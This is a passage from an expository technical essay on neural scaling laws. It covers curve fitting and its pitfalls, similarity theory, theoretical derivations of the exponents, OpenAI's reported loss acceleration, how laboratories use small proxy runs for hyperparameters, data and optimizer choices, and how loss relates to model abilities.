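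Outsiders also can't examine this evidence closely. The report plots the points and the fitted curve, with compute scaled so that GPT-4's equals 1, but it omits the curve's constants, the actual amount of compute, and the model's size, architecture and data mix. OpenAI made the forecast early in the run but published it only when it released the model, so readers might never have heard of the forecast if it had been wrong.

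A forecast published before the run avoids this problem. More recent work at least states how far it extrapolates. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a project named Delphi, whose scaling laws, according to its title, hold 300 times past the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than GPT-4's. Publishing the prediction, with its constants and margin of error, before the result is known would do more to make such work persuasive than extrapolating further.

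### Choosing the curve and the runs

A fit depends on many choices besides the runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws. The papers differ in the formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting method, and often omit details needed to reproduce the work. Its own experiments vary these choices systematically and show that the results can be very sensitive to them. It offers a checklist for reporting but few firm prescriptions, because no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

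The subtitle of *Ambiguous Fits* refers to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for a situation in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula are nearly such a case at small sizes. The choice of formula creates the same difficulty. Kaplan's formula of 2020 was

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β,

where N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. It has no floor, and its size and data terms interact, whereas Hoffmann's simply add up.

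*Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's interaction and compares the resulting formula with the usual one on runs from an earlier study, Farseer. The usual formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. When fitted to the full set of runs, the new formula was more accurate near the fitted range but hardly better far outside it. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, it cut the error far outside the range to about a sixth of the usual formula's. A variant of the new formula fitted that selection slightly better, but its error there was almost four times as large as the new formula's. A close fit is therefore a poor reason to trust an extrapolation, and a better check is to leave out the largest runs and predict them.

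Even estimates of the best model size at a fixed level of compute can be biased. Hoffmann's second method trains models of several sizes with the same compute, fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of size, and takes its lowest point as the best size. Under the usual formula, the true curve is steeper on one side whenever α and β differ, so the parabola's lowest point slightly misses the true optimum and shifts with the range of sizes tested. Eric Czech and colleagues analyzed these biases in a 2026 paper.

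For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models. They recommend fitting to losses from partway through training as well as final losses. Models close in size to the target usually give the best predictions, but runs with different seeds vary enough that several small models are sometimes more useful than a single larger one.

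### Complete and incomplete similarity

Engineers had fitted power laws with no theoretical exponent long before neural networks, and the Russian mathematician Grigory Barenblatt worked out how such laws relate to similarity. Suppose that a dimensionless result Π depends on two dimensionless groups, Π₁ and Π₂, and that Π₂ becomes very large or very small. In complete similarity, Π approaches a finite, nonzero limit and Π₂ drops out of the problem. In incomplete similarity it has no such limit, and Π₂ never stops mattering, but its influence takes a simple form:

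Π ≈ Π₂^p · F(Π₁/Π₂^q).

Dimensional analysis cannot supply the exponents p and q. They have to come from solving the full equations or from experiment.

Metal fatigue is one of Barenblatt's examples. Each time a load comes and goes, a crack in a metal part grows a little, and engineers fit the growth per cycle to a power m of ΔK, which measures how strongly the load concentrates stress at the crack's tip. Dimensional analysis gives

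growth per cycle = (ΔK/σ)² · F(ΔK/K_c, other groups),

where σ is the metal's yield strength and K_c its resistance to fracture. If ΔK/K_c dropped out when it was small, m would be 2 for every specimen. Measured values are usually higher. Barenblatt and Ludmila Botvina found that m depends on a group that includes the specimen's thickness. A fit to thin samples can therefore have the wrong exponent for a thick plate of the same metal, even if it describes the samples perfectly.

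The usual loss formula has Barenblatt's incomplete form. It can be rearranged as

L − E = N^(−α) · (A + B·N^α/D^β),

where N plays the part of Π₂. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, mentioned in the previous section, obtained a single curve by plotting losses in just this way. Since N and D are counts, no analysis of units could have produced α or β. The best base learning rate under μP is closer to complete similarity, because it settles at a finite limit and width drops out. The total loss has a finite limit as well, namely E, but the quantity of interest is how far a given network still is from it.

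A fitted law of this kind differs from a similarity law because a small run with the same value of D^β/N^α as a large one is not enough on its own to estimate the large run's loss. The estimate also requires E and the factor N^(−α), which can come only from a series of runs at different sizes.

### Can theory supply the exponents?

The applied mathematician Nathan Garland has argued that AI scaling laws are curves fitted to data, not laws of nature, so nothing guarantees that they will continue to hold. He is right about where the constants come from, but every empirical law begins this way. Simon and colleagues compare neural scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which were also simple regularities found in measurements. Newton later derived Kepler's laws from gravitation, and his theory also explained why planets depart from them slightly when they pull on one another. Deriving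 neural scaling laws in a comparable way would answer much of Garland's objection, and theorists have made several attempts.

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric approach, which assumes that the data has many coordinates but varies in only d independent directions. A network with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional region into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the network fits a straight-line approximation within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the cell's width, so a squared-error loss falls as N^(−4/d). The refit's α of 0.348 would imply that text varies in about 11 or 12 independent directions, while the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan fitted in 2020 with no floor would imply about 53. The theory is consistent with either exponent unless someone can measure d separately and accurately.

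Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network learns separate skills, the most useful first. If the k-th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to k^(−1−α), a network with room for only the first N skills lacks the rest, whose shares add up to about N^(−α). When data is the limit, the network learns a skill only after training on enough examples of it, so D tokens are enough for roughly D^(1/(1+α)) skills and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

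The two exponents are then linked, and this link can be tested. The refit's α of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the refit found 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, which is far off. Hoffmann's original constants come much closer, with 0.285 against a predicted 0.253, so an error in a fitting program can make a theory look better than it is. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists had used those original constants in their explanations of scaling.

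*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of training text, using statistics that can be measured without training a network. If the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them as n^(−b), and correlations weaker than about 1/√D can't be detected from D tokens, then a network can learn to use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its limit shrinks as n^(−g) with n tokens of context, the loss above the floor should fall as D^(−g/(2b)). With b and g measured from the text, the prediction matched networks of two designs trained on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

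This is much closer to what Newton did for Kepler, because the calculation uses no training runs. But it covers only the data exponent, and the networks and datasets were small. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, also from 2026, tries to explain unequal exponents by how sparsely features occur in the data. An engineer would still have to fit the curve in either case, because an exponent alone gives only its slope, and the loss of a particular run also depends on A, B and E.

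### One fit, one recipe

If the exponents come from the data, changing the data should change them, and it seems to. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024 that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. Chickering and colleagues' image generators needed about ten times as many tokens per parameter as language models. The constants in a loss formula therefore describe one recipe, meaning a combination of architecture, data, optimizer and scaling rules. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 applied to DeepMind's text and its way of splitting text into tokens, and doesn't carry over to code or to another company's vocabulary.

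The loss depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, but one uses tokens that are 10% longer on average. Its loss will be 10% higher because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes of text instead removes this difference, though not the effect of a different test set.

Choshen and colleagues found that model families often scale similarly enough that a single run of a new recipe, combined with exponents borrowed from other families, gives a usable prediction. This helps when the new recipe shifts the loss curve up or down, but fails when it changes how quickly loss falls. One run isn't enough to determine which case applies.

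### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss record

Laboratories keep changing their training recipes, so a company's losses over time need not follow any one fit. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay, gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase. A base model has been pretrained to predict text but has had no further training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

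*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, plots these losses against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because the fit has four constants, including the date of the break, and few models to determine them. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and the fit leaves out its internal model. But the change is too large to be an artifact of the fit.

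A standard fit would have suggested that progress slows down instead. If compute quadruples every year and the recipe stays the same, the refit's exponents imply that the distance between the loss and its floor shrinks by about 22% a year. A loss that starts 0.40 above the floor would fall by 0.088 in the first year, 0.068 in the second and 0.053 in the third. For progress to speed up, compute has to grow faster than before or the recipe has to improve.

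OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A LessWrong comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar account based on public information. In that account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the compute that had become available in the meantime. If so, some of the steep slope reflects catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it.

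Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens should be longer and its losses per token higher. That could hide progress between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's losses barely moved, and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not explain the steep fall since February unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

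Other companies have begun to publish such figures. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, which is directly comparable to OpenAI's numbers because both companies used the same tokenizer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's curve. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

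None of these records gives the floor, and OpenAI says that it does not know the inherent entropy of its test data. The size of the recent advance depends heavily on the floor. If we use the refit's exponents, which come from a different recipe, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to a later OpenAI model's 0.76 would take about 13 times as much compute with a floor of 0.5 and about 1,100 times as much with a floor of 0.7.

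OpenAI also expects further new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. It published this forecast in advance but named no model or date. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the pace since February 2026 and nearly three years at the earlier pace.

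## What AI laboratories use small proxy runs for

AI companies use small training runs to predict a large model's loss, set hyperparameters, choose between datasets or training methods, and study faults that appear in large runs. Each use requires the small run to resemble the large one in a different way.

| Use | What the small run must preserve | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hyperparameters | The position of the best setting | The loss at that setting |
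| Choosing data or methods | The ranking of the candidates | The size of the gaps between them |
| Forecasting | A trend across several small runs | The loss of any one small run |
| Reproducing a fault | The mechanism behind it | Nearly everything else, including the learning rate |

A single proxy run rarely serves all four purposes. For example, the learning rate that makes a small model most useful for comparing datasets can be far too low to copy to a large model.

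### Which companies transfer hyperparameters

Engineers were guessing the settings of large models from those of small ones long before μP, with results that Yang and colleagues called "hit-or-miss at best". Several companies have since reported using μP or a similar method.

Cerebras, which makes computers for AI, has published the most detail. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned a μP model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings, including a base learning rate of 0.006, to five models with 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The main Cerebras-GPT family, which went up to 13 billion parameters, used the standard parametrization and learning rates in line with earlier work, from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. The losses of these models scattered noticeably around their common trend. μP lowered the loss by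 0.4%, which is equivalent to 7 or 8% of the training compute at 2.7 billion parameters by the company's own scaling fit. Cerebras' later Celerity family uses CompleteP. *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization*, also from Cerebras, reports that the company's engineers have seldom seen unstable training since adopting μP, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model. Cohere did most of its tuning on much smaller μP models and transferred the settings without retuning. It repeated the search for every model size in the family because its searches assume a fixed number of layers. Cohere therefore transferred settings across width, which μP's theory covers, but did not transfer them across depth.

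According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), engineers tried a range of learning rates during warmup and kept the one with the lowest loss at the end of it. This method avoids any transfer between model sizes, but it tests each learning rate on only a tiny part of the run. The later Falcon-H1 family uses μP instead. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) used the 0.5-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 model as a test case because it came with 35 extensively tuned μP multipliers. These multipliers are constants that the width rules do not set, like the ratio between layers that disrupted transfer in the two-layer network of Ghosh and colleagues.

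Meta developed its own technique, MetaP, for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that MetaP sets each layer's learning rate and initial weight size, and that these values transfer well across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. This claim is broader than any theorem or published experiment supports, and the announcement gives no data for it. The German company Aleph Alpha announced in *In awe at the scale of these tensors* that it had added u-μP, a variant of μP, to its code for large-scale training. This shows that the company intended to use u-μP, but not how well it worked on a large model.

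The evidence for other companies is indirect. Kosson and colleagues note that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the μTransfer paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. The files are better evidence than the citation, but neither shows how the company concerned chose its learning rate.

Published learning rates can't settle the question either. Those in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) look as if Meta had followed the 1/n rule for width n:

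| Llama 3 model | Width | Peak learning rate | Learning rate × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | 0.0003 | 1.23 |
| 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.00015 | 1.23 |
| 405 billion parameters | 16,384 | 0.00008 | 1.31 |

But an engineer who simply halved the learning rate whenever the width doubled would arrive at nearly the same figures.

Even when the best learning rate transfers across sizes, μP may give a higher loss than the default rules. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested μP on models with about 10 to 500 million parameters, trained on records of what users do. Under μP the best learning rate was 0.01 at three of the four sizes and 0.005 at the other, while under the default rules it varied by a factor of about five. Yet the default rules gave a lower loss at every size, and no other variant of μP that the researchers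 tried changed this. An engineer with enough compute to tune each model would have done better with the default rules.

### How small runs set the size of Llama 3

Meta used a fitted trend to decide how large to make its flagship Llama 3 model. It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a series of compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. At each budget, like Hoffmann and colleagues, it used a parabola to find the best division between parameters and tokens. It then fitted a power law for the best number of tokens D at compute C,

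D = 0.29 · C^0.53.

The flagship's budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit. Meta's extrapolation to this budget gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and the company built one with 405 billion parameters.

The printed constants give a different result, about 10.5 trillion tokens and therefore a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding explains only part of the difference. Meta noticed that its parabolas became flatter near the minimum as the budget grew, so a moderate error in size would raise the loss only slightly. The Chinchilla refit from the previous section describes a different recipe, but it also predicts little effect, with losses within 0.001 of each other for 405 and 600 billion parameters at this budget. Extrapolating 3,800-fold is therefore safer for choosing a model's size than for predicting its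 loss.

Laboratories have extrapolated the loss itself over very different ranges of compute. Dey and colleagues predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model to within 0.5% from models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the largest of these had used more than a quarter of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

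Meta also used small runs to choose the mix of text for training Llama 3. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested it on several benchmarks. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

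One of Meta's small-scale results did not carry over to a larger model. Near the end of training, engineers often lower the learning rate towards zero while feeding the model carefully selected text, a step called annealing. When Meta included training questions from two mathematics tests in this step, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH. The gains were negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta suggests that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need such specific training. The company still recommends annealing a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model as an efficient way to judge small datasets.

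### How often small runs pick the better dataset

A laboratory that uses small runs to choose a dataset usually trains a large model only on the dataset that did best. It never learns how the large model would have done on the others, so even an excellent result doesn't show that the choice was right. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, trained the large models on every candidate dataset. They used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

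The researchers ranked the 25 datasets by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. They then checked how often smaller models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order. Models with 150 million parameters did so for about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At the same number of tokens per parameter, training a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model.

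How well small models predicted the better dataset depended on the test. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, predictions were almost never better than guessing unless they came from a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. Part of the difficulty is noise. For some datasets, when only the seed changed, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points on most tests. Small models predicted better when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. With this measure, 0.01% of the target's compute was enough to get more than 80% of the pairs right on several benchmarks, including tests of programming.

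Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways to extrapolate each dataset's performance from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. Ranking two datasets requires knowing only which one performs better, and each fitted curve adds its own error to that comparison. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a neural network on DataDecide runs to predict each run's outcome from its first fifth. The network ranked competing training configurations correctly in 76.6% of cases, compared with about 64% for a conventional fitted curve.

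An accuracy of 80% is useful for screening many candidates but is weak support for one expensive decision. DataDecide's target model was also only about seven times as large as the proxy, so its results cannot show whether a ranking holds over a much larger change of scale. A laboratory that uses models with 1 billion parameters to choose data for one with 400 billion needs the ranking to hold over a 400-fold increase.

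### How the learning rate changes the ranking

Even at one model size, which dataset does better can depend on the proxy's learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original gave better loss and benchmark results at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at the slightly higher rate.

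Each dataset has its own best training settings, and the team that trains the full-size model will tune them for whichever dataset it receives. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison uses the lowest loss each dataset gives after tuning. Most comparisons instead try to be fair by using the same settings for every dataset. DataDecide used one learning rate for all 25 datasets at each model size, so it is an imperfect test by Wang and colleagues' standard.

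The reversal already appears in a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data and g′ the gradient on the text used for evaluation. The loss on that text changes by approximately

−η(g′ · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg),

where H describes the curvature of the evaluation loss. The first term measures how well the training data points the network towards the evaluation text. The second measures how much the step loses through overshooting, and it grows as the square of the learning rate. Suppose that g′ · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and that gᵀHg is 8 for A and 4 for B.

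| Learning rate | Change in loss, dataset A | Change in loss, dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0088 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.07 | B |

Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy with a learning rate so small that the second term hardly matters. They ranked 23 datasets twice, once using proxies with 125 million parameters and once using target models with 1 billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. When the proxies were trained at the usual learning rate of 0.0003, the two rankings disagreed badly. At 0.00001, their rank correlation exceeded 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a simplified type of network with fixed random features, they also proved that the ranking at a tiny learning rate approaches the ranking by best achievable loss as the network gets wider.

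A proxy trained this way is a poor language model and resembles the target less than an ordinary proxy does. The engineer deliberately mismatches the conditions of the proxy and the target to isolate one effect, whereas ship designers match the conditions of a scale model to those of the ship. The method works only if that effect also determines the ranking of fully tuned models, which the experiments support up to 1 billion parameters. The ranking also depends on the evaluation text, since the first term measures how closely the training data resembles it.

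### Advantages that shrink or grow with scale

Laboratories also use small runs to rank training methods, as they do with datasets, and the gaps between methods can change with model size. Many papers have reported that a new optimizer reaches a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each alternative's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the alternative used.

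Many of the larger claimed speedups came from weak baselines. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they no longer improved benchmark scores. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

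The ranking of the optimizers also depended on the length of training. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves sometimes crossed late in a run as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimizers halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that the shrinking advantage is mostly due to poor tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they derived μP rules for Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, all three optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard parametrization, their advantage quickly vanished as the models grew.

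The disagreement depends on how each group chose settings for its largest models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated theirs from power laws fitted to the best settings of smaller models. When they tested this method on AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, it came within 0.003 of the best loss. A larger error for Muon could explain why its speed-up fell with scale. By the Chinchilla refit, a fall in speed-up from 1.4 to 1.1 corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.013 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. That is about four times the error for AdamW. The speed-up clearly fell with scale in Wen and colleagues' comparison, but the cause may be the transfer of settings rather than the optimizers. Neither group went beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Moonshot AI has trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which shows that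 such an optimizer works at that size but not that it beats AdamW there.

Small runs can also undervalue a method. Suppose a method's compute efficiency relative to a baseline grows as C^0.1, where C is the amount of compute. If it only matched the baseline in a proxy run, it would be twice as efficient with 1,000 times the compute, but a laboratory that ranked methods at the proxy's size would have no reason to choose it.

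Methods that bring larger gains at larger scale may account for most of the past improvement in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much various changes between 2017 and 2023 reduced the compute needed for a given performance. Two changes of this kind made up 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was the move from Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. The estimate is extrapolated from smaller experiments, but the two changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the key difference in exponents by 25% either way.

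A laboratory can guard against both errors by comparing methods at several sizes and looking at how the gap changes. DataDecide's results suggest that this won't always improve the decision, because a trend in a small difference is hard to measure. But a comparison at a single proxy size can't show whether an advantage is shrinking or growing.

### Reproducing the faults of large models

Teams that trained large transformers in the early 2020s found that runs sometimes became unstable with settings that had worked on smaller models. Few researchers could afford to study such failures at full size. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that raising the learning rate can provoke two of these failures in small models.

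One kind of training failure begins in the attention layers, where the scores that compare tokens grow until each token attends to only one other. Engineers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller language models and found that the same fix, normalizing queries and keys, worked there too. It let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Without the fix, the highest safe learning rate fell as models grew, so a rate that worked in a small model could fail in a large one.

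In the other fault, the output scores drift towards very large negative values late in training. This appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. A small penalty on the drift, which engineers had first used on a much larger model, again solved the problem.

The researchers then predicted that a larger model would diverge. Every run whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged, so for each learning rate they fitted a curve to the largest score against model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve was above 10,000 at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest score close to the curve's prediction. To check that high scores cause the damage, they imposed them on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than the loss of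 a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

Raising a small model's learning rate resembles cooling the gas in a wind tunnel. In both cases, engineers adjust a quantity that is easier to control than size to reach a regime that normally requires a larger object. The largest attention score plays a role like that of the Reynolds number, since training failed at about the same score in models of different sizes.

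The resemblance is limited, however. A formula gives the effect of cooling on the Reynolds number, whereas Wortsman and colleagues had to measure how learning rate and size together determine the attention score. Matching the Reynolds number also makes the whole flow similar, whereas a small network with a high learning rate shares one fault with a large network, and its loss and most of its other behaviour may be quite different. Yang and colleagues' experiment with a divergence at width 8,192 was closer to true matching, because μP's rules determined the corresponding settings at width 256.

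The same approach revealed an unexpected problem. As models grew, their gradients shrank towards 10⁻⁸, the usual value of the small constant in Adam's denominator. Once the gradients are close to that size, the constant makes the updates smaller. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. CompleteP later included a scaling rule for this constant.

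Later work has also used small runs to find faults in large runs, even when the small runs cannot reproduce them. The 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run had a numerical error that depended on the batch size per processor, so raising a small model's learning rate would not have revealed it. Comparing the run's loss curve with a small model's helped to show when the error began. Before such comparisons, Bergsma and colleagues note, engineers mostly relied on their own judgement to decide whether a run had recovered from a sudden rise in loss or needed a restart. Wortsman and colleagues studied only slow divergence, not these sudden rises.

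### What laboratories leave unpublished

Outsiders can confirm that some companies use proxy runs, but they can't work out how often the results are misleading. This is because reports on finished models describe the settings and data that the company chose, and seldom mention a learning rate that failed to transfer or a dataset that did best in every small run but worse than expected at full scale. Meta's remark about annealing is one of the few published examples of such a failure for a large commercial model.

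Published tests also use models far smaller than the largest ones. The largest μP test cited in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* comes from *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) and reached 10 billion parameters. Command A is 11 times that size, and the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, has nearly 2 trillion parameters in total. Their developers' use of transfer shows confidence in it, but there are no comparison runs to show how much a different learning rate would have improved these models.

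Competition makes disclosure less likely. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep improvements in data or algorithms secret, or find some that work only with its own models and equipment. A company may also keep its failures secret, since disclosing them would save competitors from repeating them. The published record therefore probably makes small runs look more reliable than they are. Independent researchers are more willing to report unfavorable results, as Zhou and colleagues did for μTransfer, but they rarely have the compute to test the model sizes that matter most to the leading companies.

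Even the companies may not have some of the missing evidence. To learn whether a transferred learning rate was the best one, or whether a rejected dataset would have been better, a laboratory would have to repeat the full-size run with the alternative, and proxy runs are meant to avoid that expense.

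## What loss does not reveal about a large model's abilities

In a small, smooth pipe at Reynolds numbers below about 2,000, the flow is orderly and the friction factor falls in proportion to 1/Re. An engineer who extends that relationship to a Reynolds number of 10,000 predicts only about a fifth of the true friction, because the flow has become turbulent by then. Measurements below 2,000 show no sign of this change, but the engineer can observe it in the same small pipe by raising the Reynolds number to 10,000.

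Some of the abilities people use language models for, such as writing working programs, seem to appear in large models with as little warning as turbulence. If so, even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. How far the comparison holds depends on whether these jumps in ability are real and whether anyone can bring a small model into the large model's regime.

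### Abilities at successive levels of loss

OpenAI published its loss record in a November 2026 essay, which also lists the abilities the company's models had at each loss on its own code. The last column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Ability | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
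| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought, meaning written reasoning before an answer | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | 45% or more |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |

Ten percentage points separate a fluent chatbot from a system that solves open problems in mathematics. OpenAI writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says more bluntly that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where on the axis. OpenAI expects further abilities at around 0.7, but it does not know what they will be and may have no tests for them yet.

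The list is also weak evidence that falling loss caused each ability. Training methods, compute and the amount of reasoning per answer all changed over the same years, and Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation is due to everything improving at once. The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI warns that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

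### Equal loss and equal ability

Something like a similarity law connects loss with ability when models train on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. A small network trained on a lot of text should therefore score about as well as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. Matching the loss is like matching the Reynolds number, in that the small model's score applies directly to the large one.

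But a small network cannot reach a large network's final loss. According to the Chinchilla refit, a model with 1 billion parameters would stay above a loss of about 2.17 however much text it was trained on. Even with unlimited text, a model would need about 11 billion parameters to match the loss of 1.974 predicted for Chinchilla. Naval engineers faced a similar obstacle with a model submarine that they would have had to tow at 370 knots, but they could change the fluid. To predict abilities at a loss no model has reached, a laboratory has to extrapolate from higher losses.

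### How often a task follows a simple trend

Such extrapolation works for a minority of tasks, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of various sizes, and asked how many followed a simple curve such as

score = a · e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did so. On some of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, or changed direction partway. Some tasks showed heavy noise or no trend at all. On the remaining tasks, which Lourie, Hu and Cho call breakthroughs, scores rose along an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. These come closest to the onset of turbulence.

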